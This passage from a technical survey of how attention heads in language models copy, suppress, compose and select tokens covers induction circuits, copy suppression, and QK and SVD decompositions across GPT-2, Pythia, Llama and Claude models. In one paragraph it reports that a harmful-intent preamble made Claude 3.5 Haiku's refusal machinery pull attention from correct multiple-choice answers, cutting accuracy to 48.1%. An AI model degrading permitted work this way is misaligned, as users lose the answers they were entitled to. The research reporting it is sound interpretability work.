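| 50 that contributed most to the answer's logit from that passage | 0.000 |

Scoring heads by where they attend was still useful. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the heads selected using the attention-based score did more damage than removing those selected using the logit-based score. But only the logit-based score identified heads whose removal caused severe damage in all six models.

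### Heads that lower the logit of what they attend to

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit in GPT-2 small, do almost the reverse of copying. McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and called its behavior copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

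For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, its OV circuit puts that token among the ten whose logits fall the most. Its QK circuit responds to what the model is about to predict. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query that points in a token's unembedding direction gives its highest score to that same token's key. The head therefore attends to a token because a prediction of it is already in the residual stream, whereas in a copying head the attention leads to the prediction.

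To check how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for tokens that the model already predicted strongly. The reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's output probabilities.

Copy suppression seems to limit the model's overconfidence. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 reduces a measure of overconfidence that most other heads increase. McDougall and colleagues do not know whether this is why such heads form. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models.

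This behaviour also helps explain why disabling the name movers did so little damage. Once the name movers stop promoting a name, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounts for 39% of the model's recovery. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) lists the same two heads among those that earlier studies credited with supporting a remembered fact over a conflicting word in the prompt. They may do so by suppressing the copied word rather than by supplying the fact.

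In the Pythia models, suppression develops later than copying. Dahiya and Blondin traced the head that most lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished 160-million-parameter model. When the model was performing worst, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention and barely changed the name's logit. By the end of training, it gave that mention 93% of its attention and lowered the logit by 6.22. Copying the finished head's four matrices into the early model was enough to make that model prefer the correct name on average. Someone who saw only the 93% could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was about to output the repeated name.

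### Heads that write something else

Some OV circuits map each token to a related one. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that attend to "Monday" and raise the logit of "Tuesday", or attend to "1" and raise the logit of "2". To test a head, they ran each token's embedding through the first MLP, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The head passed for that token if the token's successor got a higher logit than any other member of the same sequence. They called it a successor head if it passed for more than half of the numbers, days, months and letters tested. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

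A head that promotes the next item in a sequence can also copy the item it attends to. In GPT-2 small, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) gives head 9.1 a successor score of 87% for the numerals 1 to 97 and a copy score of 59%. The scores add up to more than 100% because attending to one numeral can raise the logits of both that numeral and the next.

Other heads write the opposite of the word they attend to. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), and it answered "grand" (big). A limited set of heads connected features for "small" to features for "large". These heads attended to the adjective partly because the query contained features for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers weakened those query features, the model predicted "petit" and its synonyms instead.

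A head can also output information other than a candidate for the next token. When Kamath and colleagues asked the same model whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and wrote features for a plausible property. Other heads did so if the two didn't match, and wrote features for a false statement. Later layers turned these features into "Yes" or "No". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

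*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes attention heads in a model trained on a number puzzle. Each of these heads attends to the digits already in one region of the board, lowers the logits of those digits there and raises the logits of the missing ones.

Function-vector heads supply the task instead of the answer. To find them, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages each head's output over many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms, then inserts that average into prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. A head scores highly if the average helps restore the correct answer. Averaging removes any particular answer, so the head must contribute information about the task. Feucht and colleagues transferred the outputs of such heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model still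 translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

Even heads that respond to the examples in a prompt can work against the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labeled A or B and asked them to label a new pair. Some task-sensitive heads supported the correct label and others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and task. Nearly all of the harmful effect of one head in Pythia-410M came through the positions of the example labels, which were the tokens the model had to choose between.

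### Predictions that come from elsewhere

A copying head can also work normally yet have little influence on the result, because attention supplies only some of the terms in a logit. Another term comes from the direct path from the current token's embedding to the unembedding. In a model with no layers, this path produces the whole prediction, and the best it can do is match how often each token follows each other token in the training data. In larger models, it accounts for common token pairs that the other components miss.

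The direct path can even produce what looks like copying. McDougall and colleagues note that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each token raises its own logit through the direct path. The model therefore tends to predict the current token again, without any head attending to it.

MLPs supply much of the information a model learns in training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual picture of an MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the stream and the second writes the associated information back. A model can therefore answer "France" to a question about Paris even when "France" is not in the prompt. Heads may still help by moving information about "Paris" to the position where the model answers, but they do not copy the answer from a token they attended to.

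Gema and colleagues tested whether the heads that find answers in a text also matter for this kind of recall. When they disabled those heads, the models named the country a city is in, answered questions about well-known facts and did simple sums about as well as before. So these heads aren't the main source of the answers, though other heads could still contribute.

When an answer requires more than copying, attention heads sometimes make larger direct contributions to the logits than MLPs do. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) compares answers that a model can copy from its prompt with correct answers that it has to put together. In every model that mostly avoided copying, a selected group of heads contributed more to the correct answer's logit than the MLPs did. The heads that promoted the copied answer also remained active. In one model, their effect was as large after 1,049 billion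 training tokens as after 168 billion, although the model had meanwhile moved from copying to composing its answers.

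## How do heads in different layers find the right token together?

A copying head helps only if it attends to the right token, and often the token alone doesn't show that it is the right one. For example, the word "Sally" doesn't indicate that it followed "Aunt" in a particular text. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information to the residual stream at "Sally" before a later head can use it to find the token. Two heads compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output as input. Heads in the same layer cannot compose because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it.

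### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, one for each matrix a head uses to read the residual stream. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the position the later head attends from, which changes the later head's query. In key composition, it writes at a position the later head might attend to, which changes that position's key and therefore its attention score. In value composition, it writes information at an attended position, and the later head passes that information on.

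Label the earlier head 1 and the later head 2. The earlier head adds Σ_m α^1_jm W_OV^1 x_m to the stream at position j. If we substitute this into the later head's score and output, each kind of composition appears as a separate term:

Query: Σ_m α^1_im (W_OV^1 x_m)^T W_QK^2 x_j / √d_k

Key: Σ_m α^1_jm x_i^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 x_m / √d_k

Value: Σ_j Σ_m α^2_ij α^1_jm W_OV^2 W_OV^1 x_m

The score also gains a fourth term, in which the earlier head supplies both the query and the key.

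With value composition, the two heads act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV circuit is W_OV^2 W_OV^1, and its attention weight from position i to position m is Σ_j α^2_ij α^1_jm. If two heads in successive layers each give 90% of their attention to the previous token, the virtual head gives at least 81% to the token two back. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend one token back but not two, and suggest that virtual heads may already attend two back.

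The larger gpt-oss model has about 2.6 million virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. But in a two-layer model without MLPs, removing all the value composition terms while keeping the attention weights fixed made little difference to the loss. Elhage and colleagues think these terms may matter more in larger models.

Query and key composition change the attention weights, so a virtual head cannot reproduce their effect. They let a head select a position based on the tokens before it or on what earlier layers have computed about it.

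### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. An induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. This takes two heads. The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the information that B followed A cannot be stored at the first A and has to be stored at B.

In the sequence A B … A, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from B to the first A and records in B's residual stream that the preceding token was A. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys that contain this information. B's key does, so B gets most of the attention, and the OV circuit copies B as in any other copying head.

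The table follows the text "7 K 2 Q 7", with a score of 6 for a matching mark and 0 for everything else.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | K | after 7 | 6 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 2 | after K | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | Q | after 2 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 7 | after Q | 0 | 0.002 |

The model predicts K. If the previous-token head gave half its attention to the previous token and the other half to positions with a value of zero, the marks would be half as strong, so K's score would fall to 3 and its weight to 0.83.

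With a perfect previous-token head, the sum in the key composition formula reduces to a single term, x_i^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 x_(j−1) / √d_k, so the induction head compares its own token with the token before position j. For this to work, W_QK^2 W_OV^1 must match tokens with themselves, which Elhage and colleagues checked with the eigenvalue test they used for copying. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying circuit. They had selected these heads for strong key composition, which does not guarantee positive eigenvalues.

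When the model received a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence. In normal text, when the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to the first position and do nothing.

Real induction circuits are often more complicated than the two-head version. Elhage and colleagues first reported that a single first-layer head fed all the induction heads in their model. After fixing a bug in how they measured composition, they found that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that add position vectors to the stream can also form induction heads through arithmetic on positions.

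When A has occurred several times with different successors, a mark that records more than one preceding token helps distinguish them. The July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the match in terms of features. If the current token is X, the head's query matches keys preceded by X, and if Y came before the current token, it also matches keys with Y two tokens back. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to the most recent successor, some attend more to the first, and some select a successor depending on the tokens that preceded A.

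### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues traced induction in a full-size model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". They broke down the attention scores into pairs of query and key features and found both steps of the circuit.

At the first "Sally", one group of heads attends to the "Aunt" before it. Their scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads read the "Aunt" feature and write a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". They function like previous-token heads, but their attention depends on the earlier token being a title, not just on its being one position back. Position probably matters too, since the heads could otherwise attend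 to the wrong title in a text with several titled names, but Kamath and colleagues did not study it.

At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally" and carries the name to the output. Their QK circuits combine two heuristics: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. Only the second depends on what the earlier heads wrote.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried the most information between the two positions. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of those heads but left the values alone, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model could no longer repeat the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which showed that the general preference for names was not enough to single out "Sally".

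With a longer name, one attention score can combine several matches. If "Aunt Mary Sue" appears in a text and "Aunt Mary" appears again later, the model predicts "Sue". The query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary". The "name of aunt/uncle" features in the query also match similar features in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little to the score.

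This means the QK interaction has rank at least 2. A rank-1 circuit reduces the query to one number and the key to another, then multiplies them. If both matching pairs scored highly in such a circuit, the mixed pairs would have to score highly too. Kamath and colleagues call even two pairs a dramatic oversimplification. The heads' queries also have a constant part that favours name tokens in general.

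### Matching on sound or meaning

The match depends on features, so the tokens need not be identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting heads across a large sample of text, showed one head of Claude 3.5 Haiku attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so ordinary induction could not explain this.

The largest contribution to the score paired a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the output side, the head read "the current token is a line break" and wrote "say a line break". Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, and that once the head attends to a position, it copies like a literal induction head. The same head also does normal induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to whatever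 followed an earlier "I'm".

Other heads in the model match words with their translations or antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers tend to match exact tokens, while those in middle layers more often match fuzzily. This order makes sense because a head can match on sound or meaning only after earlier layers have written those features. The usual score for finding induction heads measures attention to the token after an identical one, so it misses many heads that match fuzzily.

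The concept heads of Feucht and colleagues differ from literal induction heads in what they copy, which is a representation of a whole word instead of a single token. The rhyming head still copies a single token but accepts a looser match.

Composition can also make a head attend to a token that seems unrelated to the subject. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at the "a". The later head seems to give high scores to pairs of places that don't belong together, and it gave one to Ivory Coast and Zambia.

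Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with the name of Zambia's capital cut the attention to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. These swaps show that the country in the query matters. The evidence for the earlier head is less direct. That head writes exactly the features that the later head's keys read, but Luger and colleagues do not report removing it.

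### Selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question

To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to find the right answer and output the letter in front of it. Kamath and colleagues proposed a chain of steps for the World War II question described earlier. One head copies "B" onto the tokens of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A head at the final position attends to those tokens because of that feature and copies the "B" to the final position. This leads later heads to attend to the letter "B" itself.

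Their feature pairs support the middle of this chain. The selecting heads' queries have a constant part that favours correct answers in any context, and the heads favour them more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls the second pair "need-MCQ-answer" in the query and "correct answer" in the key. Luger and colleagues found that one such head selects content in a similar way in dialogues and sentiment labels, so it is not used only for answering test questions.

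Moving the "correct answer" features to another option changed the model's choice, but it is less clear how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The features seem to combine "1945" with the question's reference to the end of the war, but the rest of the computation is hidden in parts of the activations that no feature explained.

A pair of features can also lower an attention score. When Anthropic put a statement of harmful intent in front of 129 two-option questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. The "correct answer" features usually remained stronger on the right option, but the selecting heads no longer reliably attended to that option. A refusal feature in the query was interacting with harm-detection features in the keys, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.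 Weakening the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a good objection to treating "correct answer" features as the whole explanation. A model cannot mark an option as correct before it has seen the question, and the causal mask prevents it from seeing the question when the options come first. Even when the question comes first, the model may need to see the second option before it can mark the first, for example if the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors.

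Models can still answer when the options come before the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91.8% on a set of easy science questions with the options first, compared with 98.6% with the question first. The heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer were nearly the same in both cases, and the top ones appeared in the same order. Two 3-billion-parameter Llama models showed the same overlap on simpler tasks.

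This rules out a mark on the option as the only method. It is weaker evidence about what the model does when the question comes first, because the comparison covers only heads with a direct effect on the output. The post acknowledges that different earlier circuits could feed the same heads. When the question comes first, the final heads might find the answer through a mark in the answer's key. When the question comes last, they might find it through details of the question in their own query. The experiments also used only Llama models, and Kamath and colleagues studied a different model.

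Other work supports the view that choosing the content and producing the letter are separate steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) varied the letters and the contents separately and concluded that models first select the content and then attach it to its letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) ignored the letter the model produced and read the answer from the match between queries and keys in certain "select-and-copy" heads. This improved results by up to 16% for Llama-2-7B, which suggests that the model sometimes selects the right option but fails to produce its letter.

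### How GPT-2 small steers its name movers

The induction and multiple-choice circuits both mark the target token. In GPT-2 small, the heads that solve the two-name task mostly change the query instead. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name mover heads could attend to either name, and John appears twice. Wang and colleagues traced what makes these heads attend to Mary, a mechanism that is part of a circuit of 26 heads.

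At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads also signal the repetition, but they do so by attending to the token after the first "John", which previous-token heads have marked. So a head with an induction pattern does not always help by predicting the next token.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act next. From the final position, they attend to the second "John" and write into the part of the residual stream that the name movers use to compute their queries. The changed queries give both mentions of John lower attention scores, which leaves more attention for Mary.

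Wang and colleagues found these heads with the replacement test that had revealed the name movers, this time applied only along the path to the name movers' queries. Four heads stood out, and replacing their output narrowed the model's preference for Mary. The researchers did not test the keys this way because they reasoned that Mary's name comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task.

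The signal these heads send varies between prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the two-name task one prompt at a time. Their method splits the output of every earlier component along the directions that a head's W_QK uses. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention weight on the chosen token drops below a threshold. On this task and two others, most signals used a single direction.

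The circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names made a large difference, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different groups and identified the right name in different ways. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in several languages, the circuits shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from 15 templates, so their account describes the heads' roles better than the exact signals on any one prompt.

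### When other heads take over

Intervening on one group of heads often has less effect than expected because other heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers in GPT-2 small, part of the recovery came from heads they call backup name movers, which normally don't move the correct name to the output but start to do so when the regular ones are missing.

The freezing experiment by Kamath and colleagues suggests that later heads also compensate in the "Aunt Sally" case, since a frozen head cannot move its attention. The researchers did not identify which heads compensate.

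Composition means that later heads can compensate when an earlier head is removed. A later head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, which no longer contains the removed head's output, so its attention can change even though its weights stay the same. A small drop in performance after removing a head is therefore poor evidence that the head contributed little.

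## What do the subspaces of trained heads encode?

The heads that recognise "Aunt Sally" match particular features in the query with particular features in the key. The individual entries of a query or key mean nothing by themselves, so researchers look for meaningful directions, in three main ways. QK attribution starts from features already extracted from the residual stream. Contrastive covariance compares cases where a property matches with cases where it doesn't. Singular value decomposition uses only the head's weights.

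### Splitting a score into feature pairs

QK attribution, the expansion that Kamath and colleagues used on the multiple-choice question, splits a score into one term for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature. The features never add up exactly to the stream vector, because a sparse autoencoder also has a constant term b and leaves an error e. The terms sum to the exact score only if the expansion includes pairs that involve b or e, such as b^T W_QK h_b / √d_k. A term with the constant on the query side is the same for every query, so it represents a standing preference, such as the one for name tokens in the "Aunt Sally" heads. Nobody can yet interpret the terms that involve an error.

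The signs of the terms can show what a head checks. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that test whether a banana is yellow also test sums. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether 18+5=23, a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 is active at "23". Paired with the "5" feature in the key, it raises the scores of heads that respond to a match and lowers the scores of heads that respond to a mismatch. When "6" replaces "5", the signs reverse. The weights show the same contrast without any features, since the eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the match heads and mostly negative in the mismatch heads. A positive eigenvalue means that two positions get a higher score if they share the corresponding direction.

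A large term in one position's score need not affect the choice between positions, because the competing positions may have the same term. Suppose a text contains three names, and a match between "name" features adds 3 to the score of each. A match between "aunt" features adds another 1 to Sally's score alone. The "name" match is the largest term in Sally's score, but Sally gets 58% of the three names' combined weight with or without it. The "name" match affects only how much weight the names get relative to other words.

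### A head that selects by elimination

In some cases, the competing positions explain almost entirely why a head attends where it does. For example, Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test the head they had seen attending from "Ivory" to the Zambian features. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to the only non-European country in a list.

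Luger and colleagues tested this systematically on 185 generated sentences, each of which named five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, although one was not. In 98% of cases, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They call this same-set suppression.

They then compared the head's query for each country with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.47 between a country's query and the keys for its own cities, and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse its sign. The head's arbitrary coordinates affect the size of the −0.47, but not the sign of a dot product between a query and a key.

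A foreign city can therefore get most of the attention weight without matching the query. If its score is 0 and the four home cities each score −3, it gets 83% of the five cities' combined attention weight. A list of feature pairs for the foreign city alone would show almost nothing to explain this.

This is only part of what the head does. In the text about Zambia, the pair of Ivory Coast and Zambian features raised the score, so the head doesn't work only by lowering scores. Many of its strongest examples in ordinary text have no odd one out, and some aren't about places.

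### From feature pairs to rules

A feature pair explains attention on one prompt. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to turn such pairs into general rules for GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and asked what makes each output feature active. If u is the direction that detects an output feature in the mixed value, then

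u · g_i = Σ_j α_ij Σ_b u · W_V h_b

where h_b runs over the features at position j. An input feature contributes strongly if the position gets a large attention weight and W_V maps the feature close to u.

The simplest rules resemble the skip-trigrams of one-layer models, with features in place of tokens. For example, one output feature in the first layer activates when "If" appears earlier and the current token is "then". Around 100 rules of this kind described a majority of features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and were described less well by them. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts in which a feature was most active from 100 in which it was inactive. It therefore provides little evidence about weak activations.

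Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, in which a distracting token draws attention away and turns off the output feature. One feature marks the end of a web address by attending from "com" back to "://". If "twitter" appears, it attracts the attention instead and suppresses the feature. Over a quarter of the features in the first layer had such rules. Adding the distracting token to the start of a text lowered the output feature's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. These rules are hard to notice by looking only at texts that activate the feature, because the distracting token is missing from them.

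A few features depend on counts. One becomes more active when "games" appears several times, because the copies together get more attention. These rules assume that a single feature at each position is enough to determine attention. Friedman and colleagues note that this assumption fails when, for example, a match in content raises an attention score but a large distance lowers it.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

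QK attribution can find only the features that an autoencoder has learned. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead choose a property and measure how queries and keys vary together when it matches. They compute

ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | mismatch]

where E is an average over many examples. The product q k^T is a table with d_k rows and columns that holds every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. Its diagonal adds up to q · k, so the diagonal of ΔC adds up to the average amount by which a match raises the dot product.

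Singular value decomposition then breaks ΔC into pieces:

ΔC = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_m^T

Each u_m is a direction in query space, each v_m is a direction in key space, and σ_m measures the strength of the pair. The u's are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank of a property by counting how many of the largest σ's they need for the squares of those σ's to reach 99% of the sum of all the squared σ's.

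A strong pair shows that queries and keys vary together, but its contribution to the average dot product is σ_m (u_m · v_m), and this contribution is zero if the two directions are at right angles. We therefore also need evidence that the directions line up, or that altering them changes attention.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a single head with a task whose answer they knew. The head receives 16 vectors, each containing two codes and one of ten labels, called the payload. Another vector, the selector, contains the codes of one target position but no label. The head must use the codes to find the target and output its label. In one version, the codes z_1 and z_2 are lists of r_1 and r_2 random signs, each +1 or −1. Fixed random matrices A_1 and A_2 embed the codes in the 16 vectors, and different matrices B_1 and B_2 embed them in the selector, so the head has to learn which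 directions in the selector correspond to which directions in the 16 vectors.

To isolate the first code, each comparison uses two keys with the same second code. One key has the same first code as the query, and the other has a different first code. Everything that involves the second code then cancels, which leaves

ΔC = W_Q B_1 (E[z_1 z_1^T] − E[z_1 z'_1^T]) A_1^T W_K^T

where z'_1 is the mismatched code. For random signs, the first average is the identity matrix, and the second is the identity matrix multiplied by −1/(2^(r_1) − 1), because the codes other than z_1 average to a small vector in the opposite direction. The bracket therefore has rank r_1. So does ΔC, as long as W_Q and W_K both preserve every sign of the code.

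The trained heads had 8 or 16 dimensions. They solved the task with 99% accuracy, except that 8-dimensional heads reached only about 85% when the codes were continuous numbers instead of signs. The method found the correct rank of both codes as long as r_1 + r_2 was below the head's dimension. For a code of three signs, the eight possible codes formed the corners of a cube in the recovered subspace, with queries and keys at the same corners.

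Lee and colleagues then swapped parts of the key at the target with parts of the key at another position. When they swapped only the parts in the recovered subspaces of both codes, all the attention moved from the target to the other position. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention. This comparison becomes uninformative as r_1 + r_2 approaches the head's dimension, because even a random subspace then covers nearly the whole key.

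When the two codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head encoded them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Parts of the first code then interacted with parts of the second, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks. Lee and colleagues suspect that the softmax makes superposition workable, since small errors in the scores do little harm if the target's score is still clearly the highest.

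With enough room, the head matched each independent number in a continuous code separately instead of treating the code as one unit. ΔC finds the subspace for whatever property a researcher chose, even if the head divides the information differently.

### Categories, order and words in Llama 3.1

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They started with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each prompt contained a list of items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, followed by a request for one category. The matching keys came from items in that category, and the mismatched keys from the other items.

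Each of five categories gave a ΔC of rank 1, but this is weak evidence on its own. If every query for fruit were the same vector q, ΔC would be the outer product of q and the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key, which has rank 1 whatever the head encodes. The positions of the keys and queries are more convincing evidence. In the subspace spanned by the five directions, keys clustered by category, and each category's queries lined up with its keys. With 13 categories, related ones such as birds and other animals, or states and cities, lay near each other.

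In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of two keys that lay in this five-dimensional subspace. Attention shifted, for example from a fruit to an animal, much more than when they swapped the parts in a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention didn't shift, so the head also uses information outside the subspace.

Each prompt in the second set described nine objects in labeled boxes and included a question, such as which box the jam was in. A model can find the box in at least two ways. It can use the jam's position as the second object mentioned to find the second box, or it can use the word "jam" to find the box associated with it. Lee and colleagues studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

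| Property | Rank of ΔC | Effect of swapping that part of the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | usually 2 or 3 | moves some of the attention |
| Identity of the word | usually 9 or 10 | moves some of the attention |
| Both | | moves most of the attention |

Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The ranks levelled off as the number of objects grew, so the heads do not use a new direction for every position or word, and nine positions in two or three dimensions must share directions.

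The two properties are hard to separate completely, because the box with the right order is also the box that goes with the right word. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem for order by measuring ΔC with one fixed object and testing the swaps with other objects.

They also split each query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the word subspace and a remainder. Since a score is linear in the query, it splits the same way:

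s_ij = (q_order + q_word + q_rest) · k_j / √d_k

In one example, a head relied more on words than on order, but a visible part of its scores came from the remainder. Splitting the scores also showed errors that the attention weights could hide. In these errors, the order part favored one wrong box and the word part favored another. If the two subspaces overlap, the size of each part depends on which subspace the calculation removes first. Swaps in Qwen3-4B gave similar results for both categories and boxes.

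Contrastive covariance has the disadvantage that someone must already know which property to look for. It cannot reveal what is in the remainder.

### Reading directions from the weights

Singular value decomposition can also be applied directly to W_QK, which needs neither features nor examples. The score becomes

s_ij = Σ_m σ_m (u_m · x_i)(v_m · x_j) / √d_k

with at most d_k terms. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is 128 terms, whereas QK attribution can produce thousands. Here u_m and v_m are directions in the residual stream, so they do not depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates. In W_OV, v_m is a direction that the head reads at the attended position, and u_m is the direction it writes in response.

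These directions may not mean anything, because singular vectors must be at right angles to each other even when the model's features are not. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition also doesn't determine their vectors uniquely.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give conditions under which singular vectors do match features. They consider a head that should attend when the query position contains feature x and the key position contains feature y. They prove that training leads to a W_QK of rank 1, whose query-side singular vector is proportional to (X X^T)^(-1) x, where the columns of X are all the features that occur in queries. If the features are spread evenly over the space, X X^T is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular vector points exactly along x. Otherwise it tilts away from directions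 crowded with other features. The key side works the same way.

When a small model learned its features and its attention head together, the head's singular vectors moved toward the features that mattered for attention, and those features became orthogonal to the other features, which reduced interference. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to detect, all the relevant features matched singular vectors. When the features were instead fixed and about as unevenly spread as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

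Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether those features match singular vectors. If they do, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for a position. They measured this preference as relative attention, which Franco and Crovella (2025) defined in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* as a position's score minus the average score of the other positions.

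For heads that take part in the two-name task in Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so ranking directions by σ can miss the ones a head uses. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the concentration in a few terms. Low rank alone therefore does not explain the concentration, though this result does not show that each direction corresponds to one feature.

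The method that traces the two-name task one prompt at a time uses the same directions. It works with attention weights instead of scores, so it accounts for competing positions. For models with rotary encoding, it applies the rotation to the stream vectors instead of the weights, which leaves one W_QK per head. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals that the method found, then tested whether the descriptions could separate texts with a strong signal from random ones. A description passed if it did this reliably better than chance, so it may still be incomplete. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

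In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) searched for the directions that GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They multiplied each singular value in the heads and MLPs by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions while pushing as many as possible toward zero. For W_OV and the MLPs, they replaced the removed directions with activations from an altered prompt.

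| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy after removal | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person | 91% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Continue with a greater number | 95% | | | 0.33 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 97% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The result is strong for pronouns and rather weak for numbers. On the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues also found separate directions for "he" and "she" and could flip the model's prediction by changing the strength of these directions.

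Ahmad and colleagues interpreted several directions in head 9.6, one of the name movers. One responds mainly to the first token of the text. Another separates people from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". A third responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention than at later ones. They based these interpretations on which tokens have high values, and they acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes.

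### When features share directions

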